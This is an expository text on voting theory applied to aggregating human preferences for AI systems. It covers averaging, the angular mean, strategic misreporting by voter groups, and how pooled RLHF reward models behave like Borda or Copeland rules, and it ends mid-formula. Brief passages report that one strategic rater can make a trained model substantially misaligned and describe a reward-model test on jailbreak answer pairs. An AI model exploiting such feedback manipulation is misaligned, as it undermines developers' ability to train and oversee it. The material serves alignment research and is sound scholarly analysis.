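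There is an argument for using noisy ballots if the aim is to maximise total utility. A voter who slightly prefers one option will often choose the other, so the totals carry some information about strength of preference that fixed rankings lose. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for Borda count under the Plackett–Luce model. In a large electorate, the total utility of the best option is at most

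k(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

times that of the option Borda count selects, where k measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. The limit is about 2.2 for k = 1 and about 10 for k = 10. The guarantee weakens as choices become less noisy, because nearly noiseless ballots reveal little beyond the order of the options. But it relies on one value of k for everybody. If some people's answers are noisier than others' for reasons unrelated to how much they care, the ballots misstate the strength of their preferences in the same way that the lengths of fitted vectors do.

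Averaging and voting should usually agree when voters are alike, because any reasonable method will choose the answer that almost everyone's model gives. Baharav and colleagues found that the fitted vectors in their version of the Moral Machine data did point in similar directions. Even when the two methods agree often, a group could still lose every dispute under both.

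## How often a minority gets its way, with honest and strategic answers

A group that loses every dispute may still agree with most of the system's decisions, because everyone prefers the same option in many pairs. Feffer and colleagues therefore measure influence using only contested cases, the pairs that two groups rank in opposite order.

### From angles to shares of decisions

Feffer and colleagues model a population with two groups. Members of the majority all share one preference vector, members of the minority all share another, and both vectors have length one. The minority is a fraction α of the population, where α is less than half. They acknowledge that real groups are more varied, but the simplification makes it possible to see what averaging does to a minority.

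How often two vectors agree depends on which options come up. Feffer and colleagues assume that the options come from a spherically symmetric distribution, which looks the same after any rotation around the origin. The difference x − z between two random options is then equally likely to point in any direction.

A voter prefers x to z if β·(x − z) is positive, which means that the difference points to within 90° of β. For two voters, only the part of the difference that lies in the plane of their two vectors matters. In that plane, a line perpendicular to each vector separates the differences that the voter likes from those the voter dislikes. The two lines cross at the same angle θ as the vectors. The voters disagree when the difference falls into one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge is θ wide, so together they cover 2θ out of 360°, which gives

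share of pairs on which the two agree = 1 − θ/180°

or 1 − θ/π with the angle in radians. Voters with identical vectors always agree, those with perpendicular vectors agree half of the time, and those with opposite vectors never do. The vectors (1, 1.5) and (4, 2) from the earlier example about lives and legality are 30° apart, so these voters would agree on about 83 per cent of random pairs.

The same formula gives the minority's share of contested cases. Suppose the groups' vectors are an angle θ apart and the collective vector lies between them, at an angle ψ from the majority's. The groups disagree on θ/180° of all pairs, and the majority loses to the minority on ψ/180° of all pairs, so the minority wins ψ/θ of the contested cases.

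Under averaging, the collective vector is (1 − α) times the majority's vector plus α times the minority's. It extends (1 − α) + α cos θ in the majority's direction and α sin θ at right angles to it, so

tan ψ = α sin θ / ((1 − α) + α cos θ)

For a minority of 30 per cent at 60° from the majority, this is 0.26/0.85, so ψ is 17°. The minority wins 17/60 of the contested cases, or 28 per cent. Other cases work out as follows:

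| Minority's share of voters | Contested cases won, groups 60° apart | 120° apart | 170° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 21% | 4% |
| 40% | 39% | 34% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A minority always gets its way less often than its share of voters would suggest, and least often when the groups disagree most. At 170°, the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so adding the minority's vector mostly shortens the majority's and barely changes its direction. Shortening a vector has no effect on the rankings it produces.

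If each pair were decided by majority vote, the minority would lose every contested case at any angle. Averaging lets the minority win a contested case when the majority is nearly indifferent between the two options and the minority is not.

### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues looked for a single collective vector that treats minorities better. Their proposal, the angular mean, is the vector that minimises

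α₁θ₁² + α₂θ₂² + … + α_nθ_n²

where α_i is group i's share of the voters and θ_i is the angle between the collective vector and that group's vector.

The ordinary mean of unit vectors, rescaled to length one, minimises a similar sum that uses squared straight-line distances instead of squared angles. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ. This curve is almost flat near 180°, so turning slightly towards a group on the opposite side barely reduces the sum. The squared angle gets steeper all the way to 180°, so the groups furthest away have the most influence on the angular mean.

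With two groups θ apart, the angular mean lies between them at some angle ψ from the majority. For a minority of 30 per cent, the sum to minimise is

0.7ψ² + 0.3(θ − ψ)²

Its slope is zero when 0.7ψ = 0.3(θ − ψ), so ψ = 0.3θ. The minority wins exactly 30 per cent of the contested cases, whether the groups are 60° or 170° apart.

For more than two groups, Baharav and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee of proportionality. On average over many decisions, a group with a share α of the voters agrees with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs. By the agreement formula, this holds if the collective vector is always within (1 − α) × 180° of the group's vector. For a group of 30 per cent, the limit is 126°.

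The proof assumes that the angular mean breaks the limit, then shows that a better vector exists. Suppose the mean lies 130° from the vector of the group of 30 per cent. Moving the collective vector 108° (30 per cent of 360°) away from the group, along the great circle through both vectors, takes it past the point opposite the group. It ends up 122° from the group on the other side.

The move changes the distances to all the other groups too. A theorem about triangles on curved surfaces limits these changes, because a triangle's third side is never longer on a sphere than on a flat plane when the other two sides and the angle between them are the same. The limit for each group includes a term that depends on whether the move starts towards that group or away from it. These terms add up to zero, because at a minimum the sum has no slope in any direction. In square degrees, the total change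 is then at most

108² + 0.3 × 4 × 180 × (180 − 108 − 130) = −864

The new vector has a lower sum, so the old one was not the minimum. At exactly 126° the same calculation gives zero.

The angular mean also satisfies unanimity. If every voter prefers x to z, any vector that ranks z above x is further from every voter than its mirror image across the plane separating the two rankings, so it can't be the angular mean.

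Agreement measured over all pairs is an easier target than winning contested cases, because it includes pairs on which everyone agrees. If two groups are 120° apart, they agree on a third of all pairs, so a 30 per cent minority would meet the requirement without winning any contested cases. Under ordinary averaging, this minority falls short of the requirement only when the groups are more than about 146° apart.

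### Where the proportional share comes from

A fixed vector always makes the same choice from the same options, so the minority can get its way only if the vector favours its choice in some sets of options. In an extreme case, 70 per cent of a charity's voters want to favour large organisations, 30 per cent want to favour small ones, and nobody cares when an organisation was founded. With size as the first feature and founding year as the second, the voters' vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The ordinary mean, scaled to length one, is (1, 0), so the majority wins every time. The angular mean lies 54° from the majority's vector, at (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81), and gives most weight to founding year.

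Founding year has no connection here with what anyone wants, so it overrides the majority in an arbitrary 30 per cent of cases. The two possible vectors are equally good by the angular criterion, and a tie-breaking rule has to choose between favouring old organisations and favouring new ones. The result is also unstable when the minority's vector is nearly opposite the majority's. An error in fitting the vectors could move the minority's by 10°, from 175° on one side of the majority's to 175° on the other, and the angular mean would then swing by 105°.

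The guarantee also depends on spherically symmetric options. Baharav and colleagues consider this natural in many settings and give percentiles of independent features as an example. Strictly, the example is wrong, because such percentiles fill a cube evenly, and a cube looks different after a rotation. With two features the error is small, since each direction of difference is within about 5 per cent of equally likely. Correlated features are a bigger problem. The food-donation data include both the poverty rate and the median income of the people an organisation serves, which are usually correlated. If all the options lay along one line in feature space, a fixed vector would always rank them from one end to the other, and one of two opposed groups would lose every pair.

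Baharav and colleagues tested this by drawing options that clustered along one axis. They report that the angular mean stayed proportional on two-feature versions of real data despite substantial departures from symmetry. If the options are normally distributed with known correlations, a designer could restore symmetry by transforming the features and vectors before measuring angles.

The theorem concerns long-run averages, but a group may also want its share in every batch, meaning each set of options that the system ranks together. With two options and two opposed groups, any definite ranking gives one group nothing. Larger batches don't remove the problem. Baharav and colleagues show that for any batch size of three or more, there are some populations for which no fixed vector gives every group its full share, as measured by the worst-off group's result in each batch, averaged over batches.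 This is because a few batches lie almost on a line, and a group's good results in other batches can't make up for those.

They also prove that the shortfall shrinks as batches grow, and call it surprisingly small, but their formula gives a weaker guarantee at ordinary batch sizes. For a minority of 30 per cent and one other group, it guarantees that the worse-off group gets on average at least 12 per cent of its entitlement in batches of 10 options, 72 per cent in batches of 100 and 91 per cent in batches of 1,000. This would be of some use to a food charity with hundreds of possible recipients, but not for a car with two possible courses. Proportional Sequential Borda meets the stricter requirement whenever the shares come to whole numbers of pairs, because it can produce rankings that no single vector could.

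### Tests on three data sets

Baharav and colleagues compared ordinary averaging, the angular mean, the geometric median, Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda on data from the Moral Machine, Keswani and colleagues' kidney study and the food charity. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total unsquared distance to the voters' vectors. The researchers gave all voters equal weight and drew batches of ten options from a spherically symmetric distribution.

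In this test, the 137 voters in the Moral Machine data are countries. Baharav and colleagues pooled the answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses and fitted one vector to each pool. As in Chandak and colleagues' test, this hides disagreement within countries, and a small country counts as much as a large one. The vectors are 21° apart on average, which is evidence that typical answers are similar across countries, but little evidence about whether individual residents agree. In the other two data sets, the voters are individual participants, and their vectors are further apart, averaging 57° in the kidney data and 62° in the food data.

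The researchers report results as the worst-off voter's agreement divided by that voter's entitlement, so a level of 1 means exactly the proportional share. On the original data all five methods scored far above 1, with levels of about 11 for the food data, 111 for the Moral Machine and 132 to 135 for the kidney data. These numbers are large mainly because the entitlements are tiny. Among 404 equal voters, each is entitled to agree with 1/404 of the pairs, or about 0.25 per cent. Dividing a level by the number of voters turns it back into a plain share of pairs:

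| Data set | Voters | Each voter's entitlement | Worst-off voter's agreement, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 19 | 5.3% | 58% |
| Kidney | 404 | 0.25% | 33% |
| Moral Machine | 137 countries | 0.73% | 81% |

The methods differ by less than one percentage point on each data set. A system that ranked the options at random each time would agree with each voter on half of the pairs. That would be better for the worst-off kidney participant than any of the five methods.

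To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only two features of each data set, chosen to spread the voters' vectors as widely as possible. For the kidney data they kept past alcoholism and criminal record, for the Moral Machine the numbers of large women and male executives, and for the food data the time since the last donation and the total received. The worst-off voters then agreed with the following shares of pairs:

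| Two-feature data | Averaging | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 10% | 15% | 3.7% | 8.9% | 30% |
| Kidney | 0.07% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Moral Machine | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.66% | 3.3% | 22% |

The angular mean meets the entitlement on all three data sets, as the theorem requires. Averaging falls short on the kidney and Moral Machine data, and the geometric median falls short on the food and Moral Machine data. But a level of 3.3, divided by 404 voters, means that a voter agrees with 0.8 per cent of the rankings, and such a voter has little reason to feel represented. By the agreement formula, this voter's vector is 178.5° from the collective one. Although the angular mean's level is eleven times that of averaging, the difference is less than one pair in a hundred.

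The guarantee is this weak because it covers only people with identical vectors. If 120 of the 404 participants had slightly different vectors, the theorem would treat them as 120 separate groups, each entitled to 0.25 per cent. The rule may well give them more influence than the theorem guarantees. With two features, and if nobody's vector is near the point opposite the collective vector, the angular mean is the average of the voters' angles, so 120 similar voters influence it almost as much as 120 identical ones.

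A further experiment by Baharav and colleagues supports this. They drew random subsets of voters from the two-feature data and kept only those whose voters formed a few widely separated clusters. The levels of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters. Since the entitlement shrinks at the same rate, the worst-off voter's share of pairs stayed about constant under these two methods. The levels of the other three methods stayed near 1 and often fell below it, so the worst-off voter's share shrank towards zero. The angular mean also did better here than Borda count, which had beaten it on two of the three full two-feature sets.

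The case for the angular mean is therefore strongest for populations divided into a few hostile camps, and none of these data sets fits that description when all its features are included. No subset of the original voters was divided enough to pass the researchers' filter. The angular mean is also not always better than averaging when voters disagree. When the researchers gave voters random weights instead of equal ones, averaging had the higher level on the two-feature Moral Machine data, 2.4 against 1.5.

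### What changes when people answer strategically

The results so far assume that people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues also asked what happens if each group reports whatever vector brings the collective vector closest to its true preferences. In their model, each group can report any vector of length one, and reports it directly rather than through a series of comparisons.

Under averaging, the majority can always make the collective vector point exactly where it wants. Suppose a minority of 30 per cent honestly reports a vector 120° from the majority's. The minority contributes 0.3 sin 120° = 0.26 to the mean at right angles to the majority's true direction. To cancel this, the majority reports a vector turned 21.8° away from the minority, which contributes 0.7 sin 21.8° = 0.26 in the opposite direction. The mean then points exactly in the majority's true direction, and the share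 of contested cases the minority wins falls from 21 per cent to zero. This works for any report by the minority, because the larger group always has enough weight to cancel the smaller group's sideways contribution.

The minority can't do the same to the majority. It can turn the mean away from the majority's report by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), which is 25.4° for a minority of 30 per cent. To get this much, it has to report a vector at right angles to the resulting mean. This is enough to gain a good deal from a majority that answers honestly:

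| Who answers strategically | Contested cases won by a 30% minority, groups 60° apart | 120° apart | 170° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28% | 21% | 4% |
| Only the minority | 42% | 21% | 15% |
| Only the majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The minority gains by exaggerating its disagreement at 60° and by understating it at 170°. At 120°, its honest report is already almost the best one it can give.

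If both groups are strategic, we can look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports such that neither group can do better by changing its own. In any such equilibrium the majority gets the collective vector it wants, because otherwise it would change its report to get it. The minority therefore wins no contested cases. With a 30 per cent minority, for example, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, and the majority turns its own report 25.4° the other way to compensate.

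An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180° minus the minority's maximum pull. The limit is 154.6° for a minority of 30 per cent and 138.2° for one of 40 per cent. Above the limit, each group keeps changing its report in response to the other. Suppose the true vector of a 30 per cent minority lies 170° to the left of the majority's. The majority turns its report 25.4° to the right to offset the minority's pull. From that report, the shorter way round to the minority's vector is to the right, so the minority does better by pulling right as well. The majority then has to turn its report to the left, and the minority does better by pulling left again. Feffer and colleagues do not analyse strategies in which a group picks its report at random, so their results don't show which group would get its way in such cases.

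Feffer and colleagues argue informally that none of this requires members of a group to conspire. They all want the same collective vector, so each needs to know only the groups' sizes and where the mean currently points. Visitors to the Moral Machine probably couldn't have worked that out, and they had little reason to, since no car was going to act on their answers. Strategic answers are more plausible among the food charity's participants, who had a real stake in the result and met to discuss the method. Feffer and colleagues' results are mathematical and don't show how often people would answer strategically.

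In a system that averages raw vectors, as Noothigattu and colleagues' does, a voter could gain influence without knowing anything about the others. Consistent answers produce a longer vector, so the voter would only need to choose one simple rule and always follow it.

The angular mean is more open to exaggeration than averaging vectors of length one. With a majority of 70 per cent and a minority of 30 per cent, it lies 30 per cent of the way from the majority's reported vector to the minority's, whatever the angle between them. If the true vectors are 60° apart and the majority is honest, the minority can report a vector almost 180° from the majority's and turn the collective vector by nearly 54°. It then wins about 90 per cent of the contested cases, compared with at most 42 per cent under averaging. A strategic majority can still get its way completely. If the minority reports a vector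 120° from the majority's true one, the majority can offset this by reporting a vector 51.4° to the other side of its true one. The angular mean's sensitivity to distant vectors protects an honest minority, but it also rewards a minority that exaggerates. Baharav and colleagues' guarantee covers only the vectors that people report.

### Methods that give less reason to lie

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median is the standard example when people choose a single number, such as a tax rate, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Someone whose ideal is above the median can't raise the median by naming an even higher number.

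With several features, a designer can use the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups that coordinate. In their two-group model, both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median always return the majority's vector, because more than half of the voters report that vector. Nobody in the model then gains by lying, but a minority that wins 21 per cent of contested cases under honest averaging wins none under either median.

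The individual guarantee also fails when only the direction of the collective vector matters. It comes from problems such as choosing a location, where each person wants the chosen point to be near their own. Suppose three voters have these vectors:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Second voter | 0.20 | −0.98 |
| Third voter, honest | 0.60 | 0.80 |
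| Median with the honest report | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Third voter, false report | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Median with the false report | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The third voter's true vector gives the second feature a third more weight than the first. If the third voter reports honestly, the median gives the second feature almost three times as much weight as the first. The third voter can't raise the median of the first weight above 0.30, but can lower the median of the second to 0.40. The result, (0.30, 0.40), points in the same direction as (0.60, 0.80), so by lying the third voter gets a system that ranks all options as that voter would. A designer who adopts the coordinate-wise median to prevent manipulation would need a different proof that it prevents manipulation of rankings.

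Under random dictatorship, the designer draws one voter at random and uses that person's vector. Voters have no reason to misreport, because a report matters only if its author is drawn, and then an honest report gives the author the best result. A 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of deciding, so it wins 30 per cent of contested cases on average. This holds for any distribution of options, whereas the angular mean's guarantee requires spherical symmetry.

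If the designer draws only once for the lifetime of the system, the minority has a 70 per cent chance of losing every contested case. Drawing again for each decision gives the minority its proportional share over time, but the system may then treat two identical cases differently. Either way, the system never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In the earlier example of a depot in the north, centre or south of a city, random dictatorship would never select the centre, even though it has the highest average score.

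Feffer and colleagues report that economists have known about the method since the 1970s and mostly disliked it. Allan Gibbard, who studied it formally, called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions, and the ethics of self-driving cars may well involve such decisions.

Whether virtual democracy removes the incentive to lie depends on the number of options. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, meaning that a voter can never do better than to report an honest vector. An honest vector makes the voter's model vote for the option the voter prefers in every pair, and a vote for the other option could only help that option win. However, the minority wins none of the contested cases under this rule.

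The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Voters can manipulate Borda count, Copeland's rule and instant runoff in this way.

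In the earlier example with three recipients, three voters rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins under Borda count with 7 points to A's 6. If one of the first three submits A, C, B instead, B loses a point and ties with A. If two of them do so, A wins by 6 points to 5. These two voters still prefer B to C, but they rank B last because it is A's main rival. Feffer and colleagues warn that replacing averaging with Borda count doesn't necessarily solve strategic voting.

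Manipulation is harder in a virtual democracy than in a single election, though, because the same fitted model votes on every decision. A voter who misrepresents B today may also be misrepresenting a similar option that they want to win next week. Voters who don't know which options will come up, or how the other models will rank them, can't easily tell which lie would help. This is a practical obstacle, but the theorem still applies to small menus. With seven features, as in Baharav and colleagues' version of the food data, a linear model can rank up to eight options in any order, unless their feature lists are a special case, such as points on one line.

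Allowing chance adds few alternatives. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never select an option when everyone prefers another. These differ only in how likely each voter is to be drawn. Feffer and colleagues quote a similar result by Zeckhauser and suggest looking beyond voting to discussion among the people affected.

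Similar limits apply to systems trained directly on people's comparisons. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the standard way of training language models on human judgments when k individuals give feedback and may try to influence the result. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof and that a single strategic individual can make the trained system substantially misaligned. They also find that any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best possible policy.

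Random dictatorship, which draws one of k people at random and does what that person likes best, helps to explain the factor of k. If nobody's utility is ever negative, this method achieves on average at least 1/k of the highest possible total utility, because each person has a 1/k chance of being drawn and is then at least as satisfied as under the best policy for the group. If the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues refers to the same kind of total, no strategyproof method can guarantee much more than this lottery does.

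Their own proposal, a "pessimistic" median-based algorithm, allows a small incentive to lie in return for better results. "Pessimistic" in this field usually means relying on cautious estimates where data are scarce. If the feedback covers the relevant options well enough, the algorithm is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy for the whole group as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. This doesn't by itself protect a minority, and in Feffer and colleagues' model a minority gets nothing under medians.

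## Averaging, pooling and voting in language-model training

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from all raters, the people who compare a model's answers, instead of building a preference model for each one. Dai and Fleisig (2024) explain in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* why this process only partly resembles an election with raters as voters. Voters in an election can rank every candidate on a fixed list, but each rater sees only a few of the practically unlimited answers a language model can give. The developer also needs scores for answers that nobody has judged.

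### One score for every answer

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. Raters read a prompt with two answers and choose the better answer.
2. The developer fits one reward model to all the choices. This is usually a neural network that gives each answer a score r, and the fit maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood with r in place of β·x.
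3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the second step with five people's favourite colours:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |

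Suppose the raters compare every pair equally often and always follow their rankings. With blue's score as zero, the Bradley–Terry fit gives red a score of 0.31 and green a score of −1.24. Red comes first, although three of the five raters prefer blue to both other colours. The fitted model's predictions show how this happens:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
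|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the fitted model matches each colour's average win rate instead. Red wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with blue and 100 per cent of those with green, an average of 70 per cent. The model predicts 58 and 82 per cent, which also average 70 per cent. The observed and predicted averages are both 60 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for green.

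These averages are Borda scores in another form. Red has 7 Borda points out of a possible 10, blue has 6 and green has 2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit always ranks options in the order of their Borda scores if each option can have any score and the data are unlimited. The proof uses the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each option's score, which equals the option's actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the best fit this slope is zero, so every option's predicted win rate equals its actual one. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the scores and the win rates have the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

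A developer who pools comparisons has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without intending to. That rule has Borda count's weaknesses, including an incentive for raters to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, blue wins if green is not an option, because blue beats the only other colour by three to two.

Near-copies of an answer can also affect the result, and a language model generating the answers will often word the same answer in several ways. Suppose "navy" joins the list of colours and every rater puts it directly below blue. Blue now has 11 Borda points, red 9, navy 6 and green 4, so blue wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight in the fit when many similar answers surround it, but the developer then has to decide what counts as similar.

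Small differences in the reward model can become large in the third step. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(s·r) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty for change, the larger s is. If the original model gives the three colours equal probability, training with s = 1 produces red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent. With s = 10, it produces red 95 per cent of the time and blue 5 per cent.

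According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first take a majority vote among the raters of each pair, then fit the reward model to the results instead of the raw answers. An option's win rate is then the share of majority contests it wins, so the reward model ranks options by Copeland's rule instead of Borda count. In the colour example, this step alone would change the winner from red to blue. Taking the vote requires several people to judge the same pair and discards the size of each majority.

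### Why pooling differs from averaging

Averaging individual models combines scores, whereas pooling combines choices and then derives a score from the total. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. A company trains a chatbot to help American school students apply to college, and asks them whether they want answers to include information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of the students come from high-income families and would slightly prefer other content, but the low-income students need the information badly.

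Suppose that 80 per cent of the students have high incomes, and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with these leads for the answer that mentions the grant:

| | High-income students | Low-income students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the answer with the grant | −1 | 6 | Mean 0.40 |
| Chance of choosing it | 27% | 99.8% | 41% |

Averaging the individual models gives the grant answer a lead of 0.40, so the chatbot would mention the grant. A pooled fit uses only the overall rate at which students chose that answer, 41 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of −0.34, so the chatbot would leave the grant out. If the low-income students' lead doubled to 12, the mean would rise to 1.6, but the pooled lead would stay at −0.34 because these students already choose the grant answer almost every time.

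Pooling therefore limits each person's influence in the same way as the mean profile, which Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to use before settling on averaging. Whether the limit is good depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that averaging would properly account for the low-income students' need, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Their first point holds only if the lead of 6 reflects need, which we can't tell from the answers alone.

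Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which pooling ranks options by their average utility. Each person's utility for an option is the population's average plus a personal deviation. The condition is that these deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, with some unusual distributions excluded. It fails when people disagree much more about some options than others, as they do about the grant.

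A pooled fit can fail to put the option with the highest average utility first, even when majorities favour the options with higher average utility. In the colour example, suppose the three raters who prefer blue assign utilities of 1 to blue, 0.1 to red and 0 to green, while the other two assign 1 to red, 0.5 to green and 0 to blue. The averages are 0.60 for blue, 0.46 for red and 0.20 for green. The majority prefers the colour with the higher average in every pair, but the pooled fit still puts red first.

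Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a data set mixes two standards. They used a public collection of comparisons of chatbot answers, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model couldn't tell which standard applied to a pair. The researchers then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce something harmful, and counted how often the model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one:

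| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary pooling | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and a cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their own method, distributional preference learning, which fits a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects the choices. The developer can rank answers by the low end of the range, which penalises an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect disagreement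 between people. The test also measured the reward model's scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

### When everyone's preference loses

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score, regardless of the others' scores. A real reward model has to score answers nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features, and changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that this connection can make a pooled fit violate unanimity.

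Their proof uses six options, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four are enough. In the following version, two raters have the preference vector (1, 1) and a third has (−1, 0). They compare every pair of options and always follow their vectors. The columns show the scores under each vector, with the pooled vector rescaled to make its first weight 1:

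| Option | Features | Two raters, (1, 1) | Third rater, (−1, 0) | Pooled fit, (1, 0.49) | Mean vector, (0.33, 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3000, 2000) | 5000 | −3000 | 3980 | 2333 |
| B | (2000, 2000) | 4000 | −2000 | 2980 | 2000 |
| C | (1000, 1000) | 2000 | −1000 | 1490 | 1000 |
| D | (999, 1001.5) | 2000.5 | −999 | 1489.7 | 1000.7 |

All three raters prefer D to C, but the pooled fit scores C higher. Averaging the three vectors puts D above C, as it always does when voters unanimously prefer D. The pooled fit also fails the majority requirement, because two of the three raters have the ranking A, B, D, C, which the vector (1, 1) would reproduce.

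The fit makes this mistake because C and D are nearly identical. The model predicts a chance of almost exactly 50 per cent whichever comes out ahead, so their order hardly changes the likelihood. The other comparisons involve differences of about a thousand units, so small changes in the weights greatly affect how well the model predicts them. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. If the raters agreed on everything, the fit could keep lengthening the vector until it predicted every choice correctly. When they disagree, a long vector produces confident predictions that are wrong for some raters. This limits the vector's length, and the fit uses that length for the comparisons that affect the likelihood most.

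Ge and colleagues proved that the problem affects linear reward models fitted with any of a broad class of loss functions (measures of how badly a model predicts the choices), not just Bradley–Terry models. In this example, nobody would be much worse off with C than with D. The theorem doesn't show how large or common such errors are in trained reward models. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods.

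Their replacement has the long name "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality", Pareto optimality being another term for unanimity. It builds a ranking that some single vector can produce:

1. Count how many majority contests each option wins.
2. Rule out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. Put first the option with the most wins among those that a remaining ranking can place first.
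4. Keep that choice and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

In the example, A wins three contests, B two, D one and C none. The vector (1, 1) produces this order, so the rule returns it. Ge and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies unanimity and follows the majority's ranking whenever some vector can produce it. The rule also puts an option first if more than half of the raters do, and moving a winning option up in someone's ranking can't make it lose.

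A computer can carry out the steps reasonably quickly for a fixed list of options, but the developer must know which option the majority prefers in every pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these majority preferences from a sample, or fitting a vector to each rater and using the vectors to fill in the missing comparisons. The second method requires a model of each rater, which pooling was meant to avoid.

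Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether developers could keep the usual fitting method and change something else, and found that more flexible reward models don't guarantee unanimity. For polynomials of any fixed degree d, they constructed a counterexample with d(d + 1) + 2 options, so a quadratic model can fail with eight options and a degree-ten model with 112. Small neural networks with one hidden layer can also fail if their parameters have suitable limits.

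Changing which options are compared is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear reward models satisfy unanimity if the differences between the compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. These models can still violate the majority requirement.

If the feature differences between paired options point equally often in every direction, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to consistent raters' pooled comparisons has a preference vector that points along the mean of the raters' own vectors, each scaled to length one. At the best fit, the average of the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's equals the average that the model predicts. By symmetry, each rater's average difference points along that rater's preference vector and has the same length for every rater, so the group's total points along the mean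 of the scaled vectors. The model's predicted average points along the fitted vector, so the fitted vector must point in the same direction as that mean.

With such data, pooling gives the same rankings as averaging vectors of length one, without fitting a separate model to each rater. Like averaging, it therefore satisfies unanimity and can overrule a majority. If raters make random errors, more consistent raters have more influence, up to a limit. Real comparisons won't have this symmetry unless the developer designs or reweights the data set to produce it.

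Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind developers who give raters or AI systems written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and ask which answer follows each principle better. Each principle then counts as one voter. Thousands of people are rarely unanimous, but one of two answers will often be better on all three principles, and a reward model that prefers the less helpful, less honest and more harmful answer has clearly failed.

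### How much average utility pooling can lose

Breaking a requirement doesn't necessarily make people much worse off. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss directly. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility it could have achieved divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

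In their model, every rater's utility for an option lies between 0 and 1, and choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same strength k for everyone. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the key quantity is

D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

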